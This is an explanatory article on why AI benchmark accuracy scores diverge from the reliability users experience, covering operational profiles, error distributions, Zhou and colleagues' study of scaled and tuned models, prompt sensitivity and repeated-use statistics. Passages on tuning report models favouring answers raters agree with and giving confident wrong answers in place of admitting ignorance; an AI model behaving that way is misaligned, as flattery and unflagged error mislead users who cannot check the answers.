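# Why AI accuracy scores and the reliability users perceive come apart

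## What an accuracy score measures and what a user needs to know

Developers and independent testers rate AI systems largely by accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly on a fixed set called a benchmark. Users judge a system by how it handles their own requests. The two judgments often differ, and a system with an excellent score can seem unreliable to a particular user. The difference is easiest to see in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they accept almost any request a person can type.

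AI models can excel at difficult mathematics and still fail at visual tasks that people find easy. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest secondary-school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares that result with ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of mid-2026 on 85 picture puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Newer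 models do well on simpler material. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best answered 96 to 98% of elementary prompts correctly on a single try, although miscounted objects still accounted for 23% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested.

Each of these figures is an average over a different set of questions, so they do not contradict one another. A user's own requests form yet another set.

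### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Let p(x) be the share of a test that question x makes up, and let t(x) be 1 if the system answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. Aggregate accuracy is then

A = Σ p(x) t(x),

summed over every question in the test. In a test of 200 questions that all count equally, each p(x) is 1/200, and the sum is the number of right answers divided by 200. Where a system's answer varies from one attempt to the next, t(x) becomes the probability of a correct answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the score in this form and draw attention to its main assumption, which is that the mix of questions p stays the same whoever uses the system.

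The other term, t(x), is only as accurate as the answer key. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A refusal and a confident false answer also both score zero under a right-or-wrong key, though they affect a user very differently.

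Even when the answer key has no errors, a score can support two different claims. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes them in *New Report* (2026), which introduces a statistical guide for people who test AI. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because the test is only a sample of that larger set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still describes only questions that resemble the test's, and a user's questions may not.

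*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate change benchmarks with real conversations between people and language models. The benchmarks emphasize science and fact lookup, while the people wanted broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations. The comparison covers only climate change, so it does not show how large the mismatch is in other subjects.

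### Putting the user's requests in place of the test's

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed that developers describe in numbers how people will use a system and use that description to guide development and testing. An operational profile lists the kinds of requests a particular user makes and how often each occurs. In a later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa illustrated the idea with a telephone service that forwards calls. He used the profile to assign 85 of the 500 test cases (17%) to processing fax calls. Musa also defined a failure as any departure of the system's behaviour from what users need, and distinguished it from a bug, a defect in the code that may rarely or never cause trouble.

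Replacing p(x) with u(x), the share of one user's requests that are of kind x, gives the sum Σ u(x) t(x), which is the probability that an AI system handles that user's next request correctly.

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on task A and 80% of the time on task B. Its score on a test with equal numbers of A and B questions would be 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%. A user who sends 95% A requests and 5% B requests would see a failure rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, or about one request in fifty. A second user, with the proportions reversed, would see a failure rate of 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 1% = 19.05%, or nearly one request in five. The published score implies a failure rate of 10.5%, which is well above the first user's rate and well below the second's.

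By the same arithmetic, a change that raises the score more can help a user less. Raising accuracy on task B from 80% to 90% adds five points to the score and cuts the first user's failure rate from 1.95% to 1.45%. Making task A perfect instead adds only half a point but cuts that user's failure rate from 1.95% to 1%.

Real models show the effect too. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four models on two reading tests: BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a multiple-choice test at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. If RACE-H questions make up a tenth of the work and BoolQ questions the rest, overall accuracy is 87.3% for GPT-4o and 89.4% for Sonnet,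 a difference few users would notice. If RACE-H questions make up nine tenths, accuracy falls to 58.8% for GPT-4o and 84.6% for Sonnet. These mixes were illustrative, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but the general point holds that the mix of requests affects a system's overall accuracy more when its accuracy varies widely between kinds of request.

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. The same program can therefore be more reliable for one user than for another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) builds on this point with a research programme for testing such claims.

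Unlike the questions in a fixed test, the questions users ask depend partly on what they think the system can do, so the profile u depends on the system itself. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can reverse a ranking. If a stronger model correctly answers every question a weaker one gets right, and neither is perfect or useless, the stronger model scores at least as well on any fixed mix of questions. But when people choose the questions, there is always some pattern of choices under which the weaker model does better in use, because people trust the stronger one with work it cannot do.

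### The shape of the error distribution

An average also does not show the error distribution, which is how failures are spread across kinds of request, levels of difficulty and repeated attempts. Two systems with equal accuracy can have very different error distributions.

Imagine a test whose questions are split into five equal bands, from easiest to hardest. A system's error rates in these bands are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%, which average 30%. A later version has an average error rate of 15%, so accuracy has risen from 70% to 85%. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

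| Difficulty band | Earlier version | Every band halved | Only the hard bands improved | Easy bands cleared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 (hardest) | 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 65% |
| Mean error | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Mean error left if the user catches every mistake in bands 4 and 5 | 7% | 3.5% | 6% | 0% |

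If the error rate halves in every difficulty band, users encounter fewer errors, but the errors are distributed across the bands as before. The hardest band still accounts for half of them.

Improving accuracy only in the hard bands spreads errors more evenly across difficulty levels. The three easiest bands now produce 40% of the errors, up from 23% in the earlier version. This version is the best of the three for someone who works only on the hardest problems, but difficulty now predicts failure less well. A user who carefully checks the two hardest bands is left with an overall error rate of 6%, only slightly better than the 7% left by the same checks on the earlier version.

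A user can plan around the version that eliminates failures in the easy bands first. It has no failures in the three easiest of the five bands, so the user can hand over that work without checking it. If they check the work in the other two bands or do it themselves, they can end up with no errors, even though this version still fails 65% of the time in the hardest band.

That plan works only if the user can tell which band a request belongs to before seeing the answer. Sometimes this is easy. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) includes a task in which models that take both images and text count the crossings in a drawing of a knot. Two models, each run with and without extended reasoning, scored between 8 and 14% overall. But all four set-ups were nearly perfect on drawings with eight crossings, and their accuracy fell steadily as crossings were added, until it was no better than chance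 at twenty. A user who knows this can use the models for the simplest drawings and count the rest by hand.

More often a user has to judge difficulty by human standards, which can be a poor guide. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a science test, was for 22 leading models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. NIST acknowledges that the labels may be inaccurate even for humans. But if different questions really are hard for models, a user who relies on human difficulty could be unable to tell which answers to check. Suppose the hard questions for the version in the last column of the table are spread evenly among those that people consider easy, middling and difficult. Each group would then have an error rate of about 15%, while the overall accuracy would be the same.

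AI systems can do some tasks that people find hard but fail at some that people find easy, and researchers call this uneven boundary the jagged frontier. The phrase goes back to a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the related term "jagged intelligence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls systems jagged when they write working code but lose their way after a simple mistake in a long project. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that explaining this pattern, rather than just naming it, would require knowing which intermediate quantities a task calls for and whether the system computes and uses them. Researchers rarely know either for large systems.

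Two tasks with similar accuracy scores can also differ in how consistently models answer the same question over repeated attempts. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, results varied between questions but were fairly consistent on any one question. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the questions differed less from one another, but results on each question were less consistent. Asking again can expose an error on a task like "Formal Fallacies", because the answers may disagree. On a task like "Penguins in a Table", a second attempt will more often repeat the mistake, but a user who has found a weak spot can expect it to persist.

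### Measured and perceived reliability

The measured reliability discussed so far depends on what the system does, while perceived reliability is a person's judgement of how dependable the system is. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, define perceived reliability as the degree to which a reader judges the output to be correct, traceable to sources, coherent, honestly presented and open to correction. They built a ten-item questionnaire and tried it on 193 people in sessions meant to provoke false statements from the models. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34, the traceability of sources at 0.18 and freedom from deceptive presentation at 0.09. Their main complaint was therefore about how the models sourced and presented answers, more than about outright error. Müller and colleagues did not check whether the answers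 were true, and they leave open whether perceived reliability follows measured reliability at all.

Perceived reliability can differ from a published score for two reasons. The first is that users have different profiles. In the example above, one user sees a failure in every fifty requests and the other sees one in every five. If they discuss the system, they will disagree about how reliable it is, but both will be right, because each has estimated the failure rate under their own profile. Better information about those profiles would resolve the disagreement.

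The second reason is that users misjudge the system. Those who overlook wrong answers will think it better than it is, and those who generalize from a single absurd blunder may think it worse. Müller and colleagues remark that citing sources may raise a system's perceived reliability more than its actual reliability, because displaying a citation is easier than verifying one. Telling the two reasons apart requires a record of what users asked and which answers were right, and neither benchmarks nor opinion surveys provide one.

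### Scaling up and tuning

Developers raise accuracy in two main stages. In the first, they train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Scaling up means using more parameters, more data and more computing power. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cautions that these quantities describe what goes into a model and don't measure its capability. The observed pattern is that larger training runs have tended to produce systematically better models.

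Developers then tune the model by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's ratings of its answers. Training on the ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, teaches the model to produce answers that raters approve of. According to research that Müller and colleagues review, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Tuning can therefore raise perceived reliability more than it raises the share of correct answers.

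It is harder to say how scaling affects the shape of the errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a mathematical model in which scaling leaves that shape unchanged. Gans pictures the tasks a system might face as a river and the things it knows as the pylons of a bridge. Between pylons the system has to interpolate, on planks that sag more over longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The bridge would meet a 6-metre limit on the engineer's average but exceed it on the walker's. Statisticians call this overexposure to long gaps the inspection paradox. The weights change in the same way when we move from a test's mix to a user's profile.

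Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average to 3.4, so the cautious walker can now cross. But 80% of the walk is still over long spans, which are still four times as long as the short ones. In the full model, the pylons fall at random with density λ. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap that a randomly chosen request falls into averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the value calculated from the average gap. Raising λ shrinks all three in proportion and leaves the gaps' relative spread (their standard deviation divided by their mean) at exactly 1. The table shows this case in the column where every band halves.

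The unchanged shape follows from the assumption that new knowledge lands at random across the whole range of tasks. Gans acknowledges that real coverage is uneven and treats evening out the gaps as a separate kind of improvement from scale. If developers direct new training data at the longest gaps, the distribution flattens, as in the column where only the hard bands improve. If the new data mostly resemble what the model already handles well, easy requests improve first and the long gaps stay. The score can mathematically rise while the pattern of failure stays the same, but only tests on successive real models can show which course training has taken.

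## Where errors fall as models are scaled up and tuned

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 to see which questions the newer ones no longer got wrong. Accuracy had risen a great deal, but mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and even the best models still failed some questions that people find easy. Newer models also tended to give a wrong answer where older ones had given no usable answer. None of the 32 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, so evidence on whether the findings still hold has to come from later, narrower studies.

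### Models, questions and the difficulty scale

Ten of the models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM series, built by BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The smallest had 350 million parameters. The models included two versions of GPT-4, the most capable, from March and June 2023. Seventeen of the models were raw, with no tuning. Developers had tuned the other fifteen and had added safety training or output filters to some of them.

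Every model faced about 9,300 questions in five sets.

| Task set | Questions | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty | Example and its rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "ngiotuq": 50 |
| Cities | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the starting city is | Within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
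| Science | About 1,540 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond: 37 |
| Transformations | 730 | Edit, extract or reformat information | Length of the texts and amount of editing | List a patient's drugs alphabetically: 65 |

Zhou and colleagues gave every model each question in 15 wordings that a person might naturally use, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to mark by hand, so the team scored them with text-matching rules.

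The ratings in the last column run from 0 to 100. A rating of 35 means people estimate that the average person has a 35% chance of failing. The scale comes from the first of two human studies, in which researchers recorded how hard people found some of the questions and how well they did on them. For each task set, Zhou and colleagues chose the measurable feature that best matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, and fitted a curve that converts it into a rating. They warn against reading much into small differences, since the ratings estimate expectations rather than actual failure rates.

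The scoring also sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, rather than the usual right or wrong. Avoidant answers were refusals, admissions of not knowing and text that did not answer the question.

### Errors on easy questions

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in all the models. The correlation was high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition, so people could judge a model's chances fairly well from how hard a question seemed to them. However, they could not count on a model to get even easy questions right. Zhou and colleagues found one exception, the science set, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, once scores were corrected for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice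 ones.

Difficulty can predict errors this well even when no range of difficulty is free of them. In the previous section's five-band example, errors rose with difficulty both when every band's error rate halved and when errors disappeared from the easy bands first, but only the second case had bands without errors.

Difficulty concordance, as Zhou and colleagues measure it, distinguishes these two cases by comparing a model's successes with a step, in which the model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. If success declines along a smooth S-shaped curve, the measure equals the curve's steepest slope, so a sharp drop scores high and a gentle decline scores low. Averaged over the five task sets, tuned models were right more often than raw ones but had lower concordance. The lower concordance does not mean they had become worse at easy questions,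 because gains on hard questions also flatten the curve. Such gains fit what happened between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

Users run into trouble once a system becomes good enough to seem dependable. Nobody used the earliest models as calculators, because they could not add 20 and 183. A few generations later, models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, but in an example from Zhou and colleagues, one might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

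Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers' priorities explain the pattern. A correct answer raises a benchmark score by the same amount whether the question is hard or easy, and larger training collections tend to include more difficult material, which may displace simpler material. They did not test this explanation.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Let c, a and i be the shares of answers that are correct, avoidant and incorrect, so that c + a + i = 1. The ratio i/(a + i) is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. Zhou and colleagues call models that tend to do this ultracrepidarian, an old word for people who give opinions on things they know nothing about.

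Both size and tuning had changed across the model families, so either could have raised the ratio. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models exist in both a raw and a tuned version with the same initial training, so any difference within a pair comes from tuning. To see the effect of scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted raw and tuned models separately against the computation used to train them.

Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave far more wrong answers. Larger models were right more often but did not give fewer wrong answers, and among the raw models wrong answers increased considerably with size. In the GPT series, avoidance fell steadily from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, rose a little in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA series.

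The ratio i/(a + i), the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidances, can rise even as a model's answers become more likely to be right. Suppose an older model gets 20 questions in 100 right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 60, while a newer one gets 60 right, gets 36 wrong and avoids 4. The ratio climbs from 20/80, or 25%, to 36/40, or 90%, and the user sees nearly twice as many wrong answers. But the newer model also gives many more right answers, so the share of its answers that are wrong is lower, at 36/96, or 37.5%, compared with 20/40, or 50%, for the older model. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs this share as well as the ratio.

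When the raw models avoided a question, they mostly produced text that nobody could read as an answer, and seldom declined outright. This is what one would expect of a program that has only learned to continue a passage. Much of the fall in avoidance therefore came from models learning to answer at all, not from a loss of caution. When tuned models did avoid a question, they more often said that they did not know. Zhou and colleagues count that as progress, though it was inconsistent and too small to offset the general decline.

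Even so, the change matters to users. Anyone can see that irrelevant text doesn't answer the question, but users have to check a plausible wrong answer to find the error, and they may not know the subject.

Models rarely avoided more questions as the questions got harder, though users would be better off if they did. Zhou and colleagues found only weak links between avoidance and difficulty, in a few places such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. Elsewhere, avoidance sometimes rose at first and then levelled off while wrong answers kept increasing. The models thus had no range of hard questions that they reliably declined, and almost no range of easy ones that they reliably got right. Zhou and colleagues point to tuning as a likely cause, since it has usually penalized answers that hedge.

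### Rewording the question

Comparing results across the 15 wordings shows how often correct answers and failures persist when only the phrasing changes. Tuned models were clearly more stable than raw ones. GPT-3 davinci and the raw LLaMA models could solve some easy questions only with carefully chosen wordings, even in addition, where the task is unambiguous.

Even after tuning, models remained sensitive to wording on some questions at every level of difficulty. Some wordings also worked unusually well on hard questions but produced more errors on easy ones. A user who tries a few phrasings on a difficult problem and adopts the best could therefore get more errors in routine work.

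Newer models are still sensitive to small changes to a prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) added close variants of each prompt in IFEval, a test of whether models obey instructions. It then compared accuracy on the original prompts with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed on all ten versions of a prompt. GPT-5, the most reliable model, scored 18.3% lower on the stricter measure, and the worst model scored 61.8% lower. Some decline is inevitable when a model has to succeed ten times instead of once. Plain rewording usually lowered scores less than the other kinds of variation.

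Newer models, larger models and reasoning models generally held up better, but larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3-14B was less accurate than the larger Qwen3-32B on the original prompts but more consistent across the variants. Llama 3.3 scored 71.0 on the strict measure, while Llama 3.1 scored only 57.1. Both have 70 billion parameters, so the difference must come from how Meta trained them.

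### Whether people noticed the errors

In the second human study, participants saw questions with the models' outputs and judged each output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues worried most about participants accepting wrong answers as correct. This mistake was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Even people who can't solve an anagram can confirm that a proposed word uses the right letters.

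People could recognize hard questions, but they did not become suspicious enough to offset the models' higher error rates on them, and they often judged wrong answers to be correct. Futurism reported that participants misjudged the outputs 10 to 40% of the time.

Most participants in both studies were not experts. When a layperson accepts a wrong answer about organic chemistry, we learn little about how a chemist would have done. This is less of a problem for the difficulty ratings, because Zhou and colleagues wanted one general population for all five task sets so that the ratings would be comparable. As a result, however, many questions are rated near the top of the scale. All three of the paper's sample questions from the city task, including the one about Toronto, have ratings above 91. When a model fails at the "easy" end of that task, it may be failing at something most people could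 not do either.

### Outside reactions and later examples

Science Media Centre Spain published comments from four outside academics on the paper by Zhou and colleagues in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Josep Curto, of the Open University of Catalonia, called the paper rigorous but noted that it lacked expert participants and newer models. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, at the same university, objected to the choice of tasks. He said that anagrams, long additions and distances between cities are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tried to collect natural wordings but had no data on how often people use each one. The study therefore describes how models respond to a given kind of question but doesn't measure how often a typical user would meet a failure.

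The age of the models drew the most criticism. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. He thought the conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were similar in design to their predecessors, but not necessarily to the o1 models, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. When he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, it did much better on the problems that GPT-4 had failed.

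Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the same concern with a collection of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Llama 3.1 also got "myyum" wrong. In other examples, the o1 models spent from 50 to more than 140 seconds on questions from the hardest 1%, then gave wrong answers without indicating that they couldn't solve them.

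These examples are compatible with Haya Coll's trial, because a model can fix most of an older model's mistakes and still make some absurd ones. But neither he nor Zhou and colleagues counted how often each happens, and Zhou's group chose its examples to show that failures persist. The examples show that reasoning did not immediately eliminate errors on easy questions, but not whether it made them rarer.

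### Dutch word puzzles and the effect of reasoning

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 design on reasoning models, but a smaller experiment examines difficulty in a similar way. For *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors built a set of Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. For instance, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to "advocaat". Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and got 54% of the answers right overall. Van Noord and Voors then sorted the puzzles by how many of the three had solved them, and gave each puzzle to the models six times with the clues in different orders.

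| Model | Solved by no one (43 puzzles) | By one person (47) | By two (53) | By all three (57) | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 88.8% |

Error rates rise from left to right in all three rows, so puzzles that were harder for people were also harder for the models. The last two rows show the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut its error rate from 53.5% to 27.5% on the puzzles that nobody solved and from 12.6% to 4.7% on those that everybody solved, a larger proportional reduction on the easy puzzles. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, by contrast, the easy end had barely changed.

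The remaining errors are also easier to anticipate. The 43 hardest puzzles account for a little over a third of GPT-4.1's errors and about half of those Sol makes with maximum reasoning. Sol fails less often than GPT-4.1 on easy puzzles, but it still fails roughly one in twenty of those that all three people solved.

Familiarity seems to partly explain why people and models struggle with the same puzzles. Both did better when the answer was a common word and when the related Wikipedia pages had more readers. Three attempts per puzzle are too few to measure difficulty precisely, and the result covers only one kind of wordplay in one language. The pattern was less regular among small models with very low scores.

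### Whole tasks and single questions

Difficulty for people matches difficulty for models better across whole tasks than across the questions within one task. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on language tasks, ranked 19 combinations of task and language by how well each group performed. The rank correlation between people and language models was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For GPT-5, it was 0.47. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 19 combinations.

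*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that take text and images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks ranged from vocabulary to mental rotation, which involves recognizing a shape after it has been turned. Children and models tended to find the same tasks hard, and the agreement was closer for larger and more accurate models. It was still weaker than the agreement between two halves of the group of children, mainly because the models were so good at vocabulary and so poor at mental rotation.

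Within a task, the correlations were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher in larger models. The children were relatively better at addition and the models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally, while the models did better with three-dimensional ones. A parent who knew that a model was good at arithmetic but bad at mental rotation could still guess badly about which arithmetic problems it would get wrong.

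GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the retained mathematics questions correctly, so Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for either model. These questions form the kind of error-free region that Zhou and colleagues had looked for, but they are only multiple-choice questions for children.

### Studies that find no link

Several studies have found little or no connection between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. The broadest is by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, who collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, a formula that examiners use for school tests. It gives the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly as

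P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, without using human opinion.

Kordi and colleagues then compared these difficulty estimates with common measures, including school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, absent or negative. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition problems called MATH, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K. The same measures correlated poorly with difficulty elsewhere. In MATH, for example, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. But difficulty was consistent across models, since newer Qwen3 models that were not used to make the estimates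 also did worse on the questions estimated to be harder.

*RIDE* (2025) similarly reports that human ratings of competition mathematics deviate from the error rates of 35 models on 2,000 questions. NIST likewise found a weak relation between the GPQA-Diamond question writers' labels and how difficult the questions were for leading models.

The conflict with the Dutch puzzle results probably comes partly from how each study defines human difficulty. Van Noord and Voors counted how many people solved a puzzle. School grade and answer length do not measure how often people fail, since a grade records when pupils usually meet a topic and a long answer may be tedious without being hard. A weak correlation with either label therefore does not show that models and people fail on different questions.

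That explanation does not account for every negative result. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short answers. It measured each question's difficulty by how closely human graders agreed with one another. This measure had no observed effect on how well the models' grades matched those of people, and some of the questions that were easiest for human graders were the hardest for models. However, the 890 results come from only ten exam questions, so they are limited evidence about difficulty in general.

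Researchers have also looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. Zhang and colleagues designed 17 kinds of picture puzzle, and GPT-5.5 solved none of the puzzles in 11 of them. Kelly and colleagues included an elementary prompt in their exam only if at least one of several models had got it wrong, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers that remain. These tests show that models can fail at tasks people find easy, but not how common these failures are, because the researchers selected for them.

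### What models register about difficulty

A model could in principle warn users about questions that people find hard if it had some record of their difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for such a record in 60 models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They trained a linear formula to estimate a problem's difficulty from these numbers. For problems from an American mathematics contest, rated by how well people did on them, the estimates had a rank correlation of up to 0.88 with the ratings. The signal was clearer in larger models. For GSM8K problems, rated by how well other language models did on them, the best correlation was 0.58.

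The models contain usable information about what people find hard, but less about what language models find hard. The two sets of ratings are for different problems, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

Models do not make good use of this information when simply asked how difficult a question is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of question difficulty with students' actual results. Larger models agreed more with one another but not reliably more with the students' results. The paper attributes this partly to the models' inability to imagine not knowing what they know. It used plain instructions without examples of students' mistakes, which it acknowledges might have helped.

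### Splitting difficulty into separate demands

A single difficulty rating combines very different demands. A question may require obscure knowledge, long chains of logic or just careful attention to a lot of text, and a model may handle one of these far better than a person and another far worse. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate questions separately on 18 such demands, using scales from 0 to 5 and above. Several of them also worked on the 2024 study. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

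They tested 15 models on the questions, including o1 and smaller reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. As demands rose, success fell along an S-shaped curve. The decline was steep for attention and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge. It was much flatter for knowledge of the social sciences, where the demand level predicts success less well. Reasoning models were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, while knowledge depended mostly on model size. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the project, GPT-5 also improves on standard models but still does worse as demands increase.

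The ratings can explain results that look erratic. One of the DeepSeek-derived models answered 90.5% of GSM8K correctly but only 13.3% of the hard version of a mathematical olympiad test, though both supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. GSM8K problems typically rate 2 or below for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning, while the olympiad problems rate around 4 or 5 on some of these scales, which is close to or beyond the model's limits.

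Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular question right. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Predicting from a model's average accuracy scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, because it assigns every question the same chance. Predictions based on the 18 ratings scored about 0.84 on questions similar to those used to fit the predictor, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, at 0.88, and small models were the least.

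These models' failures were therefore far from random, even where a single human difficulty label would have predicted them poorly. But predicting them took 18 ratings per question and a record of the model's past successes and failures, and a person using a chatbot has neither.

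## How small error rates add up over repeated use

Even a low failure rate produces failures if someone uses a system often enough. In the opening section's example, a user who mostly sent easy requests saw 1.95% of them fail. If each request is an independent draw from that user's profile, the chance that 50 in a row succeed is 0.9805^50, or about 37%. For 100, it is about 14%.

This calculation needs only the average failure rate because each request is drawn independently. But people and automated workflows also send the same request many times. Then it matters whether the system fails on the same requests each time or on different ones, which the average does not show.

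### One success or an unbroken run

Let p be the probability that a system gets a particular item right on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. The probability that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k.

All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Both pass@k and pass^k equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k suits work where a user can recognize a right answer, such as code that must pass a set of tests, because one success is then enough. Pass^k suits work that must be right every time without anyone checking it.

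Two systems can both score 95% in different ways. System A has a 95% chance of success on every item, while System B always succeeds on 95% of the items and always fails on the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 95% | 95% |
| All ten attempts succeed | 59.9% | 95% |
| At least one of ten succeeds | Almost 100% | 95% |
| At least two of three succeed | 99.3% | 95% |

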